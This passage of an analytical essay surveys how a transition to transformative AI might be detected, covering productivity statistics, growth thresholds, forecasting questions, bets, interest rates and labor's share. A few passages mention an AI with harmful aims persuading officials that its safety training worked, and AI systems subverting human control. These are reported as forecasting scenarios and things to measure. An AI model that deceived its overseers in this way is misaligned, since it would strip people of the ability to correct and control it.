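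Fleming is more confident that a revival has begun. He estimates trend growth at 2.5 percent, the strongest since the boom that ended in 2005. His method draws a smooth line through the data, and the end of such a line can move a lot as new figures arrive. He also warns that official figures may leave out some unauthorized immigrants who are still working, which would understate hours worked and overstate productivity.

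The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a regime-switching model on data through the end of 2025 to estimate the probability of being in a fast-growth period. The probability was 57 percent based on labor productivity but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity. When the bank's economists gave the model data only up to 1997, the result was also unclear, although a boom had already begun. They see this as a reason for cautious optimism. The 1997 result shows that unclear signals are compatible with a boom, but not that they make one likely, because the model might give similar signals before a temporary rise.

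Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported that real pay was falling in the second quarter while productivity rose, and that workers' share of output had dropped to 52.9 percent, the lowest since 1947. Under Kahn and Rich's approach, weak pay would be a sign that the faster productivity growth may not last. But if AI lets firms replace workers, pay could lag behind productivity for a long time and would then be a poor guide to the trend in productivity.

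### Whether AI explains the faster growth

Even if trend growth has risen, AI may not be the cause. Carollo and colleagues think AI has had little effect on national productivity so far, and that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

Li splits the growth since 2023 into its sources. Investment in equipment and more intensive use of workers and machines contributed 1.3 of the 2.5 points, nearly double their earlier contribution. Total factor productivity, which would capture better technology, grew by 0.7 percent a year, compared with 0.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 2 percent during the boom. AI may still have contributed, since some of the investment was in AI equipment, but these figures give little sign that firms are using their resources much better.

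Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that his calculations showed no contribution to growth from total factor productivity in 2024 and 2025 and a decline in 2026, and that he saw no "AI miracle" in the data.

Comparisons between industries are more mixed. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but AI use explained little of the national rise in productivity growth. A few industries accounted for most of the gains. Li found that professional services, a heavy user of AI, increased its contribution to national growth more than other industries did, while the contributions of information, finance and education did not increase.

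The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information industry rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, against 2.2 percent in the whole economy. Li's comparison covered only 2024 and 2025, so both findings may be right. The information industry includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, and an effect of AI should appear first in this sort of industry. But its output per worker had already grown by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, one year is a short record, and the industry employs only 1.8 percent of workers.

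AI can also raise total output without making anyone more productive. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports a simulation with the central bank's economic model, which suggests that building data centers and the related rise in share prices have together increased US output by about 0.6 percent. The increase comes from extra spending, and Furman warns that much of the growth could disappear if share prices fell. He also sees productivity gains from AI, but calls them "debatable and not large".

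In July, Furman estimated that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total to productivity growth since 2019. That is less than a tenth of a point a year, which would take more than a thousand years to detect in national figures by the test above. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, which Furman considers most likely, the change would take about nine years to detect. The 10 percent growth that he says some people in Silicon Valley expect would be unmistakable within a year.

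## Whether warning can come before the effects

Growth figures can show that a transition has begun, but only after output has changed. Anyone who wants to prepare earlier has to anticipate it. Narayanan and Kapoor think impact-based definitions cannot help with this, because a system's effects are not yet determined when its developer releases it.

### Why a system's effects are open at its release

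Narayanan and Kapoor start their AI Snake Oil essay from the claim that AI changes the economy only through diffusion. Before a capable model can raise output, companies have to build products around it, train their staff and reorganize their work, and societies have to settle the laws and norms for using it. The two expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers.

Much of this depends on choices that nobody has made yet. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not and will not do. The same system could have very different effects under different rules. They conclude that people can tell only in retrospect whether a system was transformative, and that impact-based definitions "don't give us a way to anticipate the end result" of diffusion.

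Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the atomic bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because it was unmistakable and had immediate effects, contributing to a quick end to the Second World War. They expect AGI to have neither property, and think that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

The argument shows that testing a system is not enough to predict its effects, but its conclusion is too strong. People can often predict choices that others have not yet made. Voters don't decide an election until they vote, yet polls taken the week before are usually a good guide. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a prediction themselves when they say that diffusion will take decades. A definition also doesn't have to supply a forecasting method. The definition of a recession doesn't predict recessions, but economists can still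 forecast them from other evidence.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes the claim that AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that hospitals and courts rarely use modern machine learning for decisions about individuals. The group replies that the most eager users set the pace, and that many doctors consult chatbots without waiting for their hospitals. It thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces are the adopters that matter most. If that is right, a forecaster has to predict the choices of a few organizations instead of millions of firms. The group accepts that AI faces more barriers in factories.

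### Forecasting from an underlying quantity

Karnofsky accepted in his 2021 essays that transformative AI might not seem to be coming until shortly before it arrived. There is no measure of how transformative AI is that rises steadily from year to year. But he argued that people can sometimes foresee an unfamiliar future by tracking an underlying quantity that does rise.

His simplest example is a pan of water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F (21°C to 66°C). Anyone who knows that water boils at 212°F (100°C) can tell that it is approaching a boil before it starts to bubble. If the first 80 degrees took four minutes and the water keeps warming at the same rate, it will boil in about three more.

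To forecast an effect from its driver, people need to be able to measure the driver and know how it is linked to the effect. If the effect is sudden, they also need to know the threshold at which it occurs. Forecasting when water will boil meets all these conditions, largely because people have boiled it so many times.

Karnofsky's second example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when case numbers were small but growing exponentially. If 1,000 cases double every four days, there are about a million after 40 days. If one patient in twenty needs a hospital bed, that is about 50,000 beds. Hospitals knew how many beds they had, but not whether cases would keep growing that fast, because the virus might have spread less easily outside China. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated the curve, and "base-raters", who relied on the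 fact that the world usually changes slowly. Cowen leaned toward the growthers but did not know which side was wiser. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic eight days later.

His third example is climate change. Scientists measure greenhouse gases directly and understand how they trap heat, but can estimate the resulting warming only within a range. Because warming is gradual, they can forecast it without knowing a threshold, but forecasts of sudden consequences, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, require one and are much less certain.

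| Forecast | Measured driver | Known link to the effect | Known threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water boiling | Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Hospitals overflowing with COVID-19 patients | Case counts, though incomplete | Partly | Yes, the number of beds |
| Global warming | Greenhouse gas concentrations | Yes, within a range | Not needed for gradual warming |
| Transformative AI | Computing power and investment | Partly | No |

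The drivers of AI progress can be measured reasonably well. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, though they call computing power "necessary but not sufficient" for capability. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. They give forecasts of economic impact a low rating. Computing power is therefore a fairly good guide to test results, which are a poor guide to economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to this second step.

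The threshold is missing altogether. Karnofsky relied on researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" method, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing AI systems with the human brain. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting bounds.

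Even wide bounds can give a warning. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At the lower rate, a millionfold uncertainty about the threshold means about ten years of uncertainty about the date. A government could reasonably prepare for something due in five to fifteen years. But better algorithms lower the threshold by reducing the computing power needed. The calculation also assumes that enough computing power will eventually produce the effect, and nobody has yet seen that happen.

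### Signs that AI is speeding up its own development

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because researchers would still face high costs and slow data collection, and tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build better AI. If they are, some effects could arrive abruptly even if wider diffusion remained slow, so they consider early warning systems for self-improvement important. This implies that they think something observable inside a laboratory could give useful warning of effects outside it.

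They repeated the point in November 2025 in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect AI to transform the world within a decade or so. Both sides agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. They also expected much the same things over the next few years. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong near-term disagreements and found none. This makes early warning harder, because evidence that both sides expect cannot show which of them is right. Both sides called for measures that people could use to tell the two futures apart in time.

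Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking how AI researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labor, and how often AI systems subvert human control. They argue that existing data come mostly from capability tests, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. People can also interpret the same facts differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see researchers' current use of AI tools as the beginning of a self-improvement loop, while others see something more mundane.

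Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave AI agents six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults these researchers found, and the agents had mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

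The experiment is weak evidence of how close automated research is, because it included only two papers and the graders knew that AI had written them. Companies have also released stronger models since. The experiment is useful as a warning system because researchers can repeat it with new papers and models. If original authors began accepting the agents' work, that would be evidence of a change before any effect on output.

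AI companies would see such a transition first. Sarma and colleagues think each company may be reluctant to share its figures unless its competitors share theirs. They also doubt that governments would respond automatically to a warning. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to stay hard for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically.

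### How speed affects the time left to act

A faster transition is easier to detect but leaves less time to respond. The earlier formula for detecting a change in growth can be used to estimate both the difficulty of detection and the time left to respond. Suppose that growth jumps to a new rate and stays there, and that people want to act before the economy is twice as large as it would have been at the old rate. The economy reaches that size in roughly 70 years divided by the increase in the growth rate, measured in percentage points.

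| Change in annual growth | Years to detect | Years until the economy is twice as large as it would have been | Years left to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17 to 0.52 percent (Britain after 1801, output per head) | 73 | 199 | 126 |
| 2 to 3 percent | 9 | 71 | 62 |
| 3 to 6 percent | 1 | 24 | 23 |
| 3 to 30 percent | 1, with annual figures | 3 | 2 |

Even in the slowest cases, decades would have remained after detection. Detecting Britain's acceleration would have taken more than a third of the period, but over a century would have been left. If observers had waited twice as long to be more confident of the change, they would still have had about 50 years in each of the two slowest cases.

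Slow detection matters more for people the transition harms early. British hand-loom weavers' earnings collapsed half a century before anyone could have detected the change in national growth. To help them in time, a government would have had to track their pay.

The fast case is much harder. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining programs and benefits that workers can take from job to job take years to legislate and set up. A government that started after one year of 30 percent growth would probably finish too late. They recommend building these systems in advance and using them when economic effects appear. They think security measures should respond to capabilities instead, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.

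A gradual transition can also leave little time. The AI Futures Project expects AI progress to accelerate without any sudden break, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

### Whether the chance to act passes before output rises

These calculations assume that the need to act grows with output. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that this assumption may not hold for the most serious risks. He thought the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, would probably come before growth in gross world product noticeably accelerates.

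He first observes that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of advances in AI. They may require different abilities, and each would follow the abilities it requires after its own delay, so there is no reason to expect them to arrive together. Anyone who uses growth as a warning therefore has to show that growth would come first.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons why the economic effects might come second. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one extremely capable adviser. Companies need years to design products and build factories, while political power can shift faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might keep their best systems off the market. An AI with harmful aims might not need to seize power if it could persuade officials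 that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid.

Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thought it was already too late for others to prevent European dominance. Yet world output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

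A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* answered that growth was already unusual by 1700 in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries was a better signal than world output, and that the precedent supported his case less than he had thought. He still maintained that an observer before 1700 could reasonably have dismissed the growth as noise or recovery from earlier disasters.

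The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with the forecast. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought companies could develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, and could deploy each generation widely enough to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. This is plausible for software, which firms can adopt quickly, but less plausible for work that needs new factories or robots.

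Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a point of no return in AI development. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do, and they expect businesses to have strong reasons to keep AI under supervision. This addresses scenarios in which AI takes control by itself, but it is less convincing against another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, in which a government or company that dismisses the risks of AI uses AI to win the argument about them.

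Kokotajlo said that growth might accelerate first. His argument requires only a real chance that it won't, and he shows there is one. But the point of no return is not a better event to forecast. Kokotajlo expected people to lose influence gradually, so it might be as hard to date as the Industrial Revolution.

The right preparations depend on which change comes first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI changes little until it suddenly improves itself, with a "turbocharged economy", in which growth and unemployment rise long before that. In the first case, economic statistics would give no warning, and the most useful preparations would include plans to automate safety research. In the second, politics and institutions might have changed greatly before the most dangerous systems arrived. Forethought doubts that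 planners should focus mainly on the silent scenario, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and current systems already seem nearly capable of changing a great deal.

### The cost of false alarms

People who act on early signs will sometimes prepare for a transition that doesn't come. The United States did so in the early 1960s, when many Americans feared that automation would cause mass unemployment. The unemployment rate had reached 7.1 percent in May 1961. In February 1962, President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers. The next month, he signed a law to fund retraining.

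In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They warned that computers and automatic machines would break the link between work and income, and urged the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income. Congress set up a national commission on automation the same year. The commission reported in 1966 that technical progress had not sped up sharply, and that unemployment had been high mainly because total demand was too weak. By then unemployment had fallen below 4 percent.

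The signatories could point to a visible cause of change, the spread of computers and automatic machines, but they were wrong about how it would affect total employment. Productivity figures gave them little support, since trend growth stayed near 3 percent a year. The false alarm did fairly little harm because the main responses were a commission and retraining programs, which the government later redirected toward young and disadvantaged people. It could have done much more harm if it had persuaded Congress to reject the 1964 tax cut, which increased demand.

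Some precautions against AI would have far greater downsides than others. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature regulation could favor large companies over new ones, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what they had missed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

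The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the precaution. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 1 percent. If it costs $50 billion, the chance has to be above 50 percent. A government that takes the cheap measure whenever the chance reaches 10 percent will face about nine false alarms for every real one, even if its estimates are accurate, but it will have been right to act each time. With AI, both the chance and the loss are disputed. Sarma and colleagues note that people can justify almost any expense by pointing to a large enough catastrophe, so they favor measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as government expertise and independent testing of AI systems.

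Counting false alarms afterwards is also difficult, because a warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm. If officials close schools early in an epidemic and hospitals never fill up, some people will conclude that the danger was never real.

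## Growth rates, prices and wages as proxies

Judges scoring a forecast of transformative AI and governments deciding when to act both need something they can measure. An operational proxy is a measurable quantity or event that stands in for the transition, such as a growth rate or workers' share of income. A good proxy passes three tests. It passes the resolution test if people checking published data would agree on whether and when the proxy's criterion was met. It passes the timing test if it changes while there is still time to prepare, and the fit test if it changes if and only if AI transforms the world.

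### Growth thresholds

The best-known economic proxy comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, which a user called nostramus quotes in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Cotra estimated that world economic growth rose from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to about 1 percent after 1850. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. With current growth of 2 to 3 percent, that means 20 to 30 percent a year.

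The tenfold figure depends on the estimates used. DeLong's figures, used earlier to examine Vinding's test case, show the growth rate rising less than fivefold between 1700–1750 and 1850–1900. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) compares growth in world output per head before and after three past industrial revolutions, and represents an effect of that size by multiplying the growth rate by about 2.3. If output per head now grows by 2 percent a year, "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" could therefore mean annual growth of 4.6 percent or 20 percent.

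Tom Davidson used a higher threshold in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He examined whether gross world product might grow by more than 30 percent a year by 2100, which he called "explosive growth". For most of history, he argued, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback ended in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI that could do people's work might restore it, because a growing economy can build more computers to run the AI.

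To compare these thresholds, it helps to convert them into doubling times. The earlier rule of dividing 70 by the growth rate becomes inaccurate at high rates. The exact formula, with growth as a fraction (0.3 for 30 percent), is

years to double = ln 2 / ln(1 + growth rate).

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times |
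| 15% | 5.0 | 4 times |
| 18.9% | 4.0 | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 times |

According to the research group AI Impacts, writers had argued over whether AI would "take off" slowly or quickly without saying what would count as a takeoff. Paul Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, people would see growth averaging about 19 percent a year before they saw 100 percent.

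But a four-year doubling might give little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and still have no major effect on the economy until it was almost transformative. Suppose AI's output starts at 0.1 percent of the total and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Total output grows by 2.4 percent in the third year, 4.8 percent in the sixth and 31 percent in the tenth. If AI's output grew tenfold every year instead, Christiano's rule would still classify the takeoff as slow, even though the four-year doubling would finish only about two months before the first one-year doubling.

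### Transformation without faster growth

Vinding objected that AI could transform the world while growth stayed the same or fell. Karnofsky replied by citing a footnote in Cotra's report, in which Cotra accepts that AI could be transformative even if growth doesn't match the definition.

This reply makes the definition fit better, but it also makes it harder to judge whether a forecast came true. If a system can meet the definition without raising growth, low growth no longer shows that a forecast was wrong. The condition that people use the software wherever it is profitable has a similar effect. Suppose a government bans a system that could have raised growth to 25 percent. The system meets Cotra's definition, but a judge would need an economic model to show this, and economists disagree about the models.

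Growth figures can also miss benefits to consumers. If a free chatbot replaces a $200 consultation, measured output falls even if the patient gets better advice. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, warn that measured output may not fully reflect how much AI improves people's lives.

### How forecasters word growth questions

Forecasting sites mostly leave out the condition about profitable use and ask what the statistics will show. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Christiano's wording. In April 2025, 221 forecasters gave a 57 percent chance that a four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling. The question is flawed because its literal answer is "no" both after a very sudden takeoff and if output never doubles within four years.

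*Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) avoids this because it is a simpler question, only about whether world output will double within four years before 2050. In October 2025, forecasters put the chance at 43 percent. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), the forecast was a 58 percent chance that world GDP would grow by at least 30 percent in some year within 15 years of human-level AI.

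Forecasters seem to treat fast growth and transformative AI as separate events. In October 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was May 2042 for transformative AI and January 2055 for world output to first exceed its previous peak by 30 percent. Different people answered the two questions, so the thirteen-year gap is only suggestive. By February 2026 the median for transformative AI had moved to May 2040, according to a copy of the forecast stored by Longterm Wiki.

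Even a clear threshold can rest on a mistake. *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high*, a play-money market question copied from Metaculus, gives the American record as 8.7 percent, in 1950. But the US economy grew by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, as the country mobilized for war. Judges could still resolve the question, though a "yes" would not establish that growth had set a record.

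People write more careful rules when they have money at stake. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person that, by the end of 2033, US output per head would rise by at least 15 percent within a single year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so their side is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20 percent.

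The bettors will use one official quarterly series for output per head. In some quarter, it must be at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. If statisticians start including AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans. If the increase is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will wait for the government's third estimate for the quarter, and later revisions can't reopen the bet.

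These terms deal with most of the problems that make forecasts of transformative AI hard to resolve. But the rule doesn't require AI to have caused the growth, so a war boom like that of the 1940s could satisfy it. The bet also settles only after output has jumped, so the result gives no advance warning.

An earlier bet about AI, quoted in *Explosive Growth Bet*, covers more possibilities. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if, by January 2043, either gross world product or the world's energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent. Energy is a physical quantity, so measuring it could reveal an industrial boom that price adjustments had hidden, but not a boom that came from using existing energy better.

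### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) tested for signs that might appear before economic growth took off. He used "singularity" for a point after which improvements in computing make growth rise sharply. He wanted his tests to serve as a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was approaching one.

Nordhaus asked why the economy as a whole did not grow much faster even though the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. His explanation was that people also need food, energy and materials, which computers can't replace. Suppose a household spends half its income on computing and half on food, and always wants the two in the same proportion. If computing becomes free, the household can buy twice as much food and use twice as much computing, but further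 progress in computing will not make it any richer.

If people can instead easily replace other things with computing, they spend a larger share of their money on it as it gets cheaper, and the whole economy's growth rate moves toward that of computing. The same applies to firms choosing between workers and machines. *Failed Singularity Model*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which technology improves capital by a steady 10 percent a year and firms can substitute capital for labor fairly easily. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, although the pace of invention never changes.

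The table combines Nordhaus's analysis of consumer spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012 with the other results described in Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*.

| What Nordhaus measured | Expected before a singularity | Found? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer spending | Shifts toward goods whose prices fall fastest | No |
| Productivity | Grows faster and faster | No |
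| Prices of investment goods, relative to wages | Fall faster and faster | No |
| Capital stock, relative to output | Rises rapidly | No |
| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100 percent | Yes, but slowly |
| Type of capital | Shifts toward computers and software | Yes |

Nordhaus published the final version of the paper in 2021, before the current generation of AI. Two of the measures have since moved in the direction he associated with a singularity. US productivity growth has picked up since 2023, though this could still be luck. Capital's share of income has also risen, as labor's share fell to a record low in 2026. Neither change is close to what Nordhaus's model implies for an economy approaching a singularity.

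The tests do well on resolution because official statistics cover all six measures, although Nordhaus did not specify in advance how large a change would count. It is less certain that they would give a signal early enough. They can detect a gradual shift toward computers, but if AI has little effect until it can do nearly everything, the data would show nothing unusual before then. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* gave the tests some weight. Based on this kind of economic evidence, he would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent, but he still thought there was a meaningful chance of one soon.

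### Interest rates as a forecast

Interest rates could give an earlier signal because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argued that if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high.

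Because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. If markets were wrong, investors could profit by betting that rates would rise.

Interest rates alone can't show which conclusion is right. Markets usually combine information well, but investors have never experienced such a transition. An investor who notices that rates are wrong profits only once others agree, which could take many years, and one who expects human extinction couldn't profit after it happened.

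Interest rates also respond weakly to a modest chance of a distant boom. Suppose the real rate is normally 2 percent, but a boom might fill the last ten years of a 30-year loan and raise the rate to 30 percent for those years. A 10 percent chance of the boom would raise the fair rate on the loan only to about 2.3 percent. Even a 50 percent chance would raise it only to about 4.1 percent, because the loan is worth so much more if the boom never comes. Low rates are therefore evidence against confident predictions of explosive growth, but are compatible with Karnofsky's original 10 percent.

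A rise in interest rates would be just as hard to interpret. Rates go up when governments borrow more or when companies borrow to build data centers, whether or not the data centers become profitable.

### Labor's share and labor force participation

If AI replaces workers, more income should go to the owners of machines and less to employees. The Industrial Revolution offers some precedent, since British wages hardly rose for decades while cotton output grew rapidly. A change could therefore appear in labor's share of income before it appears in average growth.

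*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, models three paths for the US economy to 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, economic growth reaches 15 percent a year, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Nearly one in five cognitive workers, such as managers and office staff, is unemployed. Wages in their occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher. Anyone who looked only at average wages would miss much of this.

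The latest official figure for labor's share, 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, is far below the 60 percent from which Korinek and colleagues start because the two measures differ. Forecasters therefore have to specify which measure they will use. They also have to allow for causes other than AI, since Nordhaus had found capital's share rising well before chatbots were in use.

The scenarios differ little until after 2027. Korinek and colleagues note that AI has had fairly small effects on the job market so far, which could mean that its effects will stay modest or that an extreme change has only just begun. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says that it should become clear over the next year or two how quickly AI is improving and spreading. The article adds that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. Even if they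 don't, growth in the extreme scenario would reach 15 percent only two or three years after the first clear signs.

Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In the United States it was 62 percent in February 2026 (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Participation falls when people give up looking for work, a change the unemployment rate misses because it no longer counts them. Participation also varies less than the unemployment rate with booms and slumps.

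The labor force participation rate is easy to check in official figures, but it changes for many reasons. It fell from 63.3 to 60.1 percent in two months at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and an aging population is slowly reducing it now. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected it to be 55 percent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly and 59.2 percent if it progresses slowly. AI would therefore account for about four points of the seven-point fall in the rapid case, or roughly 10 million jobs. Someone looking only at the participation rate could not separate those four points from the rest.

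### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers do years of work in months or days. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

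The table shows each group's median forecasts of yearly US growth in 2045–49.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

At 3.5 percent growth, the economy doubles in about 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent. The most common reason economists gave for expecting so little acceleration was that firms take decades to adopt a new technology. They also mentioned trade wars, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, growth above 8.4 percent had only a 10 percent chance.

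The sample is small, and few of the people invited took part. The economists who did were younger than those invited and had published less in leading journals, though weighting the answers for experience and region made little difference. A larger *Financial Times* survey, of 94 economists, is less useful for scoring because its wording is too vague. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in October 2026 that 54 percent of them expected many or nearly all G20 economies to make "significant" gains from AI within ten years.

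Moll and Imas think annual growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Moll has bet money on low growth. They recommend asking how much richer people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would double the economy in 15 years. People in the AI industry often expect much faster growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent.

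Assumptions about AI explain much of the range of forecasts. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Daron Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. They used the same formula but made different assumptions about its inputs, such as how many tasks firms could profitably automate.

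The economist Tom Cunningham thinks the surveyed economists have not taken their own rapid scenario seriously. He supposes in *Taking AGI Literally* that AI can do everything a worker can, including physical work through robots, and that the effective workforce doubles every year. In a standard model, that doubling alone would raise output by about 59 percent a year (Cunningham says a third, which is too low). Once investment caught up, output would roughly double each year.

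Slow adoption would not prevent this in Cunningham's model. If firms closed only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, the economy would still almost triple in five years. But this assumes firms could add as much output in the fifth year alone as the whole economy produced at the start, which economists who expect slow adoption would dispute.

Economists also disagree about what happens if AI can do most jobs but not all of them. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the chance that AI able to do most or all human tasks would raise growth at least tenfold for a decade. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent and Besiroglu at 65 percent. Clancy imagined machines that could instantly do half of the many tasks needed to invent something. People would still have to do the other half, so progress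 would only double in speed even if every displaced worker helped. Besiroglu replied that companies could add digital workers so quickly that growth would explode even if AI couldn't do a quarter of tasks.

Clancy also argues that technologies can transform daily life without raising the growth rate. US output per head kept growing by about 2 percent a year as electricity, modern chemistry and computers spread. If AI has the same kind of effect, growth will not cross any threshold meant to detect it.

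## AI capabilities and AI use as proxies

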